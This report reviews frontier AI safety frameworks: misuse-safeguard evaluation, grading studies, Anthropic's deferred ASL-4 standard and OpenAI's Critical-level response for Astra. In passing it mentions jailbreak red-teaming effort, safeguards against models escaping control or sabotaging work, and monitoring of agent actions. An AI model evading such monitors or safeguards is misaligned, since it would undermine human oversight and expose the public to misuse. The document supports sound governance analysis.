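When OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it published the model's refusal rates but did not give a pass mark. Refusal rates from different companies are hard to compare because a developer can get a high rate by testing against old or clumsy jailbreaks. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make comparison easier.

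*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, goes further in connecting test results to a decision. It presents an example safety case for safeguards against misuse, in which a hypothetical developer hires red-teamers to attack its safeguards and uses their results to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. The developer then models how many would-be attackers this effort would deter and how much risk would remain. It keeps updating the estimate after release so that it can respond if misuse becomes easier.

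Some invented figures show how such a calculation might work. Suppose 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon. Without AI, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and with the model's full help, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. With no safeguards, all 200 get help, and the model adds 0.18 successful attacks a year.

Now suppose testers need 40 hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates that only 5% of attackers would put in that much work. Ten people would then get help from the model, which would add 0.009 attacks a year, or about one every 110 years. The safeguards would have removed 95% of the added risk.

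The 5% figure is the weak point in this estimate. If somebody posts a jailbreak online and half of the attackers find it, the model adds 0.09 attacks a year, or one every 11 years, even though the red-team result is still 40 hours. A developer can measure how long its testers take, but it has to guess how determined terrorists are and how quickly a jailbreak would spread, and the estimate depends heavily on those guesses.

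Even the better result isn't obviously acceptable. If each attack killed 10,000 people, 0.009 attacks a year would mean 90 expected deaths a year. Someone might accept that for a technology with large medical benefits, but with this calculation they would at least know the expected number of deaths.

The AI Security Institute's earlier guidance, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, is more general. It sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, plans the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and justifies its conclusion. The order is important because stating the requirement first makes it harder for a developer to decide that whatever evidence it found is sufficient, so it can fail its own test.

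### Should developers set pass marks?

Critics object that the frameworks don't state how strong the evidence that safeguards are good enough has to be. AI Lab Watch makes this objection to OpenAI's High standards for safeguards against both human misuse and a misaligned model.

Collman and colleagues make a broader version of the complaint. They reviewed five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or a plan for estimating it. They want each framework to set up a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe before and after safeguards, including an allowance for dangers that nobody has thought of. They don't insist that the framework include the numbers, since these might need constant updating. They note that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of the probability of catastrophic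 failure and the levels at which it would stop.

A reader can accept Collman and colleagues' point about missing numbers without sharing their view that an honest estimate would show further scaling to be reckless. They assessed OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company has since replaced, but the 2025 version doesn't state an acceptable level of risk either.

Developers reply that the science isn't ready. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum adds that whether deploying a model is acceptable depends on the specific deployment and the broader risk landscape.

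This is a good argument against one pass mark for every model and every company. Changing one guess in the invented calculation above changed the result tenfold, so a framework that fixed its answer to two decimal places would imply knowledge that nobody has.

That argument is much weaker against publishing a pass mark for each deployment. OpenAI's framework already requires the company to choose an efficacy threshold for every safeguard, so OpenAI must believe that it can choose sensible ones. It could publish at least some of them before testing, along with the attacker budget and the reasons for the choice. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute any numbers that developers publish, and see this as much of the reason to publish them. Critics could then argue that 40 hours of testing is too little, or that far more than 5% of attackers would persist.

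OpenAI has also shown that it can set numerical limits. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its own models during training and testing. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 30-minute limit isn't derived from a theory of AI risk and may be too long, but an outsider with the logs could check whether OpenAI had kept to it.

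OpenAI has since proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI systems can exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, it wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

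## How do independent graders rate the precision of safeguard text?

Independent graders give low scores to the safeguard text in frontier safety frameworks. In the most detailed study, even the highest-scoring company got less than half the available points for this text. But no grader has scored precision alone, and the scores also depend on how many topics a company covers and how firm its commitments are.

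### How the grading works

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed an early scheme for grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including credibility, robustness and transparency. Two of its 21 indicators are directly about wording. One is whether commitments are precise, concise and free of ambiguous terms. The other is whether the framework is detailed enough for a third party to implement it independently.

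They didn't grade any company themselves. They expected graders to give inconsistent scores, because qualities such as robustness are hard to measure, and they suggested surveying more than 20 experts and reporting how much the grades varied. A panel could also conduct a Delphi study, discussing its grades in a workshop and then revising them, or auditors with access to confidential documents could apply the criteria.

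A year later, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded all twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each framework on each criterion as 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% meant the framework didn't mention the subject, and 50% meant it covered the subject moderately well but with important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The graders checked whether a company had described a practice, not whether the practice was any good.

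The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on expert judgement. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gave seven experts a summary of the evidence on nine companies. The experts gave each company one letter grade for its safety framework as a whole, and decided for themselves how much weight to give its safeguards.

### The marks for safeguards

Overall scores in the SaferAI study ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median for risk treatment, the area that covers safeguards, was 21%. The table also includes the Future of Life Institute's grades for the five companies that both groups assessed.

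| Company | SaferAI, risk treatment | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 38% | 33% | C+ |
| Microsoft | 28% | 18% | |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 20% | C |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | |
| Amazon | 23% | 18% | |
| Meta | 20% | 21% | C- |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% | |
| Cohere | 12% | 8% | |
| Magic | 8% | 11% | |
| Naver | 8% | 10% | |
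| xAI | 5% | 16% | D |

Risk treatment also covers how often companies test their models and what they publish about the results, so the marks for individual criteria are a better guide to wording. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but didn't describe them, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% for security measures. Google DeepMind listed deployment safeguards that its response to a dangerous model "may include", and got 50% for how precisely it defined them.

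Amazon scored 74% for security measures, the highest of any company. Its security text fills nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards that an auditor could check for. No company scored above 40% for deployment safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security scores are higher because security teams can borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity, and there is no equivalent for deployment safeguards.

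The graders also gave every company 10% or less for setting a numerical standard that its deployment safeguards must meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. xAI's low score is odd because it sets a limit of one answer in twenty restricted queries. The graders may have counted that limit as a measure of the model's risk rather than of its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute recognises the limit as a quantitative threshold but points out that xAI didn't connect it to any particular safeguard. So the company with the most checkable deployment requirement got the lowest score for risk treatment, 5%, which makes that score a poor measure of how precise xAI's deployment text is.

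An earlier edition of the index, which covered the frameworks in force in late 2025, comments more specifically on wording. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic described its ASL-3 measures as "high-level outcomes", without "actionable and measurable protocols". OpenAI's framework included "only illustrative examples" of safeguards. Meta didn't prescribe a fixed set of mitigations, and Google DeepMind didn't specify the measures behind its security levels. These comments come from the evidence summaries that the panel read, not from the reviewers' grades.

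The comment about OpenAI is accurate for misuse but too broad for security, where the company lists practices that it "will require". The criticism of Anthropic also needs qualifying, because a high-level outcome can be checkable without a list of protocols. Anthropic's outcome was hard to check because it used undefined words like "consistently".

### Detail and commitment

Longer frameworks give graders more to reward, and some scores seem to reflect detail more than commitment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 50% for how precisely they had defined their deployment safeguards, although OpenAI had listed only "potential safeguards" and hadn't committed to using them. Anthropic also scored 50%, for detailed measures at ASL-2 and general outcomes at ASL-3.

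Graders also rewarded Google DeepMind for a fairly precise reference to RAND's security levels, even though the company only recommends those levels. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for describing the security it would need, largely because of that reference, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also praised its use of the levels.

SaferAI's scores do depend on how firmly a company commits, though. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI lowered the company's mark for monitoring safeguards. SaferAI also lowered xAI's marks when xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outside red-teamers test its safeguards.

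Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, used a method that does not reward detail. It comes from affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for the people who use it. A sign asking visitors to register is a "request", because they can walk past it, while a turnstile that opens only with a pass is a "demand". The researchers classified what clauses in OpenAI's framework request, demand, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse for the company's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

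The leadership can make decisions without the advisory group, so Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework "allows" the chief executive to bypass the group's recommendations and "refuses" the group any way to block that. They classified the board's power to reverse a decision "where necessary" as only a request for the board to step in. They found no demands anywhere in the framework and concluded that it doesn't guarantee any practice for reducing risk.

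Coggins and colleagues seem right about who can overrule whom, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index likewise recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group. Their broader conclusion that the framework demands nothing is less useful for judging safeguard text. Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of every company's framework. By this test, a promise to let ten hired attackers try to steal the weights is no firmer than a promise to be careful.

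The test is about whether anything forces the company to comply. Even if nothing does, an outsider might still be able to tell whether it had complied, depending on the wording. The obligation can also change while the wording stays the same. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, and OpenAI didn't have to change its text for that to apply.

Coggins and colleagues mostly classified clauses about governance, and they didn't include OpenAI's list of required security practices. One of their classifications also looks wrong by their own definitions. They say the framework "encourages" OpenAI to deploy models with a "Medium" level of dangerous capability, because OpenAI removed that level from the text. That level had no safeguards attached, so removing it seems closer to "allows".

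SaferAI's researchers gave OpenAI marks for describing practices, and it came second of twelve. Coggins and colleagues asked whether OpenAI could avoid following those practices, and concluded that it guarantees nothing. The two results are compatible because the researchers assessed different things.

### How much the graders agree

SaferAI's risk-treatment scores and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades put the five companies they both cover in the same order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In SaferAI's overall ranking, however, Meta is one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. Other graders disagree more about these two companies. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, since Meta was more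 specific about risk modelling and Google DeepMind used more discretionary phrases.

The two assessments aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which then came third overall in SaferAI's study. Even if they graded G42 scrupulously, the company had probably learned from SaferAI's help what the graders were looking for.

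The graders agree much less about how good the best frameworks are. One group gave Anthropic 34%, which would be a clear fail in most schools, while the other gave it a B-. The two groups graded different versions of Anthropic's policy, but they also used different standards, so the order of the companies is more meaningful than either grade.

It is also hard to tell how much the graders within each group agreed. The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. At SaferAI, one researcher gave the first mark for each criterion, others reviewed it, and they continued until few disagreements remained. This process makes the marks more consistent across companies, but it doesn't show how often two people working separately would give the same phrase the same mark.

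Different graders might well have given different marks, because SaferAI's scale is vague. A company gets 25% if it has "partially addressed" a criterion and 50% if it has "moderately addressed" it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about which applies. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one mark from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 percentage points to a company's overall score, and three such changes would close the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Small differences in overall scores therefore mean very little, but the scores of 41% and 5% for risk treatment are too far apart for a few borderline marks to explain. SaferAI also publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each mark, so readers can check the ones they doubt.

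The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework a C in July 2025 and a C+ a year later, although OpenAI hadn't changed the text since April 2025. The panel had gained a new member by the second grading, and reviewers may have changed their minds. A difference of a third of a grade therefore doesn't show that a text has become clearer.

### Standards from aviation and nuclear power

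SaferAI's criteria come from a proposal that adapts risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI. Some of them fit AI poorly. One is whether a company gives a probability and a severity for the risk it will accept, such as less than a 1% chance each year of more than $500 million in damage. An aircraft manufacturer can base such a figure on decades of accident records, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. A company could therefore raise its score by giving a number that is mostly a guess.

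The same problem affects safeguards against models that might escape human control. Their median score was 6%, the lowest for any type of safeguard, and most companies described research plans instead of the measures and thresholds Stelling and colleagues wanted. The criticism is accurate, but if nobody knows which measures would work, a company that invented precise ones would raise its score without making anyone safer.

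SaferAI's criteria also ask companies to pair each capability threshold with a standard that the safeguards must meet. For example, a company could require that once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, skilled testers must fail to jailbreak it in 100 hours. This borrowed idea suits safeguards much better because a developer can write and test such a requirement without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

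Comparing companies with each other also avoids much of the difficulty. A company that copied the best text from any of the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54% for risk treatment, compared with the median of 21%. Missing science can't explain that gap, because another company had already written the better text. Some of those commitments may have been easy to make, though. Companies outside the leading five had the highest mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to do what they promise.

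### Grades for older versions

Six of the twelve companies have revised their frameworks since SaferAI graded them, so the study's scores apply to the late 2025 versions. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The change matters most for Anthropic, which had the highest score for risk treatment. It earned much of that score for the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards in version 2.2 of its policy, a version it replaced in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company mainly argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

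The Future of Life Institute graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework, from April 2026, and gave Anthropic a B-, up from a C in July 2025. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade covers governance and risk analysis as well as safeguards, and reviewers praised Anthropic's definitions, threat modelling and outside reviews. A company can therefore improve its grade while promising less about the safeguards it will build. Anthropic and xAI have revised their frameworks again since the panel graded them.

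## What became of the safeguard levels Anthropic left for later?

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, described safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4, the next level up, for later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a newsletter article from May 2025, quotes the company's promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Specifically, Anthropic promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, it would define ASL-4's capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests meant to show that a model is getting close to a threshold.

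This was a sensible way to deal with ignorance about future models. Anthropic only had to specify safeguards one level ahead, rather than guess what a model five generations away would need. If a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, its engineers would already know what to build next.

Anthropic never published an ASL-4 standard. It postponed the deadline, and in February 2026 it stopped using numbered levels to set requirements for future models.

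### How the deadline moved

The change began with version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. An ASL had previously described both a class of models and the safeguards they needed. Version 2.0 used the term only for a set of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds to determine when each set applied. It also dropped the promise to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3.

Version 2.0 also left some work for ASL-4. Anthropic said it would strengthen the ASL-3 Security Standard's limited protection against insiders "as a part of our ASL-4 preparations". The passage appears in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique from the same month.

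In March 2025, Anthropic specified which dangers would need more than ASL-3. It also promised to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May, contained two thresholds connected to ASL-4:

- If a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic expected to need both the deployment and security standards of ASL-4. It planned to explain what those involved "in a future update".
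- If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries".

In the second entry, Anthropic specified an attacker and a result for ASL-4 security, but it didn't specify any measures, a test, or who would judge whether the security was adequate. It specified nothing for ASL-4 deployment safeguards.

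The new deadline was "as soon as feasible, and at minimum before training or deploying any model" that reached the relevant threshold. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to finish the definition one level early, but now it could finish just before training began. Meeting even that deadline depended on a good forecast, because nobody can be certain before training what a model will be able to do.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

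On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it had ruled out a need for ASL-4, which it still hadn't described. Obsolete argued that Anthropic had promised not to release an ASL-3 model until it had worked out what ASL-4 meant, and had released one anyway.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, it added that its current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also rejected the suggestion that it could change its commitments at any time, because its board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

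Anthropic was right that it hadn't broken the policy in force that day. It could also coherently rule out a need for ASL-4 without knowing what ASL-4 contains, since that requires only evidence that the model falls short of the thresholds. But its reply about thresholds answered only half of the complaint, because Anthropic had defined when ASL-4 would apply and critics wanted to know what it would require. Obsolete also pointed out that the policy still lacked the detailed warning sign evaluations originally promised.

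Part of the trouble was that Anthropic's promise to "define" a level can be read in two ways. In 2023 a level included both a class of models and their safeguards, so the natural reading is that Anthropic promised to describe both. The more specific clause allows a narrower reading, in which thresholds and tests were enough, but Anthropic would still have fallen short on the tests.

Critics also complained that Anthropic had dropped the promise quietly. Obsolete later clarified that the company had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history, though the history page itself didn't highlight it. Most people who remembered the 2023 promise would have had no reason to look there.

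### What the current policy obliges Anthropic to build

Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI notes that some of the industry recommendations had been unilateral commitments in the old policy. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, keeps this structure.

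The table compares the nearest equivalents in the old and new texts, but the thresholds aren't identical. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the more serious weapons threshold as the point where a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to make a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19.

| Danger | Version 2.2: what Anthropic said it would need | Version 3.4: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4: advice to the industry |
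|---|---|---|---|
| Help with new kinds of weapons | ASL-4 deployment and security standards, contents to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; policy advice for governments | Even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably; security roughly at RAND SL4 |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Security research projects, central logs, alignment assessments, better jailbreak-finding, Risk Reports | Security roughly at RAND SL4; internal controls that bind even the chief executive |
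| Sabotage by the model itself | A case that Anthropic had reduced the risk to acceptable levels, once a model could replace a junior researcher | An account of capabilities, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the model won't carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |

For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic must therefore apply ASL-3-strength protection more widely. One part of that protection has a fairly clear minimum, because Anthropic's classifiers must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it introduced to block help with weapons. Someone with access to the old and new classifiers could test this by attacking them and comparing the results. But the reason for a higher level is to stop attackers who can beat ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't promise to do that.

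For automated AI research, Anthropic writes that it "will" complete the security projects, keep the central logs, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. These plans are concrete, but according to a footnote, the column they appear in only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The security projects and logs come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". The policy doesn't require Anthropic to finish this work before it trains or releases a model that crosses the threshold.

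The firmest new duties concern publishing. Anthropic must maintain a Roadmap and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report must describe Anthropic's safeguards, discuss how well they work and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Some reports also need outside review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

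Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes. For example, if a report describes two-person approval for copying model weights and Anthropic later drops the rule, it can comply by disclosing the change in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. Under the old standards, Anthropic had to meet the requirement before it could deploy.

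Anthropic has already had to apply the new text. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold.

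A reader of version 2.2 would have expected at least ASL-4 security to follow. But it isn't certain that the old threshold would have been met, because Anthropic had changed the definition. In 2024, it set the threshold at about two years of normal progress in one year, which it estimated as a thousandfold increase in effective training compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods). The current text also requires the rate of progress to double, but relative to a baseline without significant help from AI. In its example, baseline growth of 9-fold a year would have to become 81-fold.

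Under version 3.4, the determination led to the plans in the table, some of which were unfinished. Anthropic had written in its Roadmap that it might reach automated research as soon as early 2027 and expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. When it declared the threshold met, the target date for comprehensive logging was still seven weeks away and the date for its broad programme of security improvements was nearly eight months away, though neither delay broke the policy.

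### Why Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards in advance

One of several reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

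The automated-research threshold has the same problem. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's unredacted August figures that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, compared with a threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

This is good evidence that thresholds are hard to apply, but it has little to do with what should happen once a model crosses one. Anthropic could be unsure whether a model needs ASL-4 and still know what ASL-4 is. It also already had a workable rule for itself, which was to apply the stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out that a model needed them. Anthropic mostly complained that the uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and competitors to act. That matters for a policy meant to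 influence the industry, but a definition of ASL-4 would have been useful even if nobody else had adopted it.

Anthropic's second reason was that one company might not be able to provide the highest levels of protection alone. It cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic also worried that if it paused to build safeguards while other developers continued, the least careful of them would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

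The RAND quotation concerns SL5, but what Anthropic now recommends for the most dangerous models is closer to SL4. The practical evidence is also mixed. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run models for inference (answering requests) in isolated environments "in the near future". Isolating inference is easier than isolating all the research that goes into a model, so this doesn't show that Anthropic could meet SL4 or SL5 alone, but it suggests that what one company can do is still changing.

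Even if SL4 is too hard to promise, Anthropic can still describe it, as it does in its advice to the industry. The old policy also allowed for competitors with weaker safeguards. A footnote to version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic said the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen, so it could have kept the stricter requirements and used the exception if that changed.

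One decent reply is that an exception a company expects to use isn't much of a commitment, and that an open admission may be better than a strict text that everyone inside the company privately thinks is impossible to meet. Anthropic also says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing that, because readers might have had trouble spotting a weak ASL-4. But Anthropic could also have published a demanding ASL-4 and stated which parts it couldn't meet.

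The third reason is that nobody knows enough about future models. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the tests or safeguards those models will need. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, in whatever way suits the model.

In 2024, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the new ASL-3 text for failing what it called the LeCun test, which asks whether the policy would be enough if another lab adopted it, even one that took the risks less seriously. The test is named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk. But one critic in the discussion changed their mind and concluded that committing to particular safeguards in advance would waste resources, because nobody knew which would work best. They preferred commitments about the process, which in their strong versions would include outside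 auditing.

Anthropic has since provided an example of such waste. In its Roadmap, it set a goal of running an oversight process to check that a sample of its training data fitted the constitution, the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The process found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. If a higher safety level had made the process a binding requirement, staff might have spent years running a check that added nothing.

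This example is an argument against fixing a measure in advance. Anthropic could instead have specified which attackers ASL-4 safeguards had to stop, what result they had to achieve and what evidence would show it. It had already specified the first two for security. Anthropic also knew more in 2025 than it did in 2023, when ASL-4 was expected to be several model generations away. It declared the automated-research threshold met only about eighteen months after it released Opus 4.

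Replacing levels with arguments also makes it more important who judges the arguments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He sympathises with not knowing every red line in advance, but thinks it a bad sign if a company can't describe any. Anthropic concedes much of the first point, acknowledging that developers may differ greatly about what a good safety argument looks like. It would like third parties to decide whose arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, with approval from the board and the Trust if the case depends heavily on risks that other developers already create.

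Anthropic's experience is probably the best argument for specifying safeguards early. It credits the ASL-3 requirements with pushing it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, because staff knew they couldn't launch certain models without them. ASL-4 specified no safeguards, and it's hard for a blank standard to motivate anyone to build a particular thing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ASL-3 also came due first.

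### Is a dated goal better than an undefined level?

The Roadmap was meant to keep this motivating effect without the binding requirement. Its record so far is mixed, though fairly easy to follow:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep users' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then chose not to set a further goal |
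| Prototype extremely secure working environments | 15 May 2026 for the first phase, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than bug bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
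| Log and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The jailbreak goal shows how informative this format can be. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, but they can see what Anthropic compared and debate whether the comparison was fair.

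The last goal is much less informative. Anthropic says that security depends on the weakest link, but it aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements. By that reasoning, one missing improvement could matter more than all the completed ones.

Anthropic can also move or retire a goal, and it has done both. It promises to try not to weaken goals just because it can't achieve them, and it logs each change with a reason. When it delayed the prototype work, it said it wanted to put the resources into the broader security programme first. That may well have been the safer choice, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account. Missing a date has no automatic effect on a model's release.

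Outsiders could learn almost nothing from ASL-4 about what Anthropic was building, but they could easily have noticed if the company had announced that a model had reached an ASL-4 threshold and released it without publishing a standard. The promise behind the level was also stronger, since Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic could have written the standard at the last minute and set it to match whatever protection it already had.

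Outsiders therefore learn more about the safeguards from a dated goal, but less about what would make Anthropic stop. Anthropic could provide both kinds of information by making a specific goal a condition of release. For example, it could promise not to release a model past the automated-research threshold until its logging system was running and had caught an agreed share of staged thefts.

Anthropic is still willing to hold models back. It clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies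 need to slow down. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic will spend the six-week delay building new protections, and that Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The policy contains no safeguard standard that an outsider could use in January to judge whether Anthropic ought to be satisfied.

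## What did OpenAI's Critical level require once a model reached it?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes safeguards for the High threshold in an appendix but defers those for the more dangerous Critical threshold. Critical was therefore a placeholder level, like Anthropic's ASL-4. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI kept its level, and in September 2026 it announced that Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical for cybersecurity.

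### An instruction to halt

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, gives this instruction for a model that reaches the Critical level: "Until we have specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical ..." Nearly identical sentences cover biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

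"Halt" is one of the firmest words in the framework, and it gives OpenAI a strong reason to write the missing standard, because development has to stop until it does. But the halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, and the framework doesn't require it to publish them. The framework doesn't define "development" either. The word might cover only training that makes the model more capable, or also testing, research on safeguards and use by OpenAI's own staff. It's also unclear whether OpenAI would have to stop work on the model's successors.

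OpenAI expected to fill this gap before any model reached the Critical level. It wrote in 2025 that it had no such models and expected to update the framework again before it did.

### Four weeks in 2026

OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a public release in 27 days:

| Date | OpenAI's finding or decision | What stopped and what continued |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical | Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls stopped; the rest continued |
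| 18 August | It reported a two-week training pause and planned to revise its framework | The largest planned training run and many other workloads were on hold; smaller-scale training continued |
| 28 August | New requirements for the large run were in place | The large run restarted; some small experiments stayed on hold |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | |
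| 3 September | It released Astra | |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its first conclusion the night before it published, after a few days of internal tests. It promised isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of all Astra's actions as an agent. It paused only the internal work that didn't yet meet these requirements.

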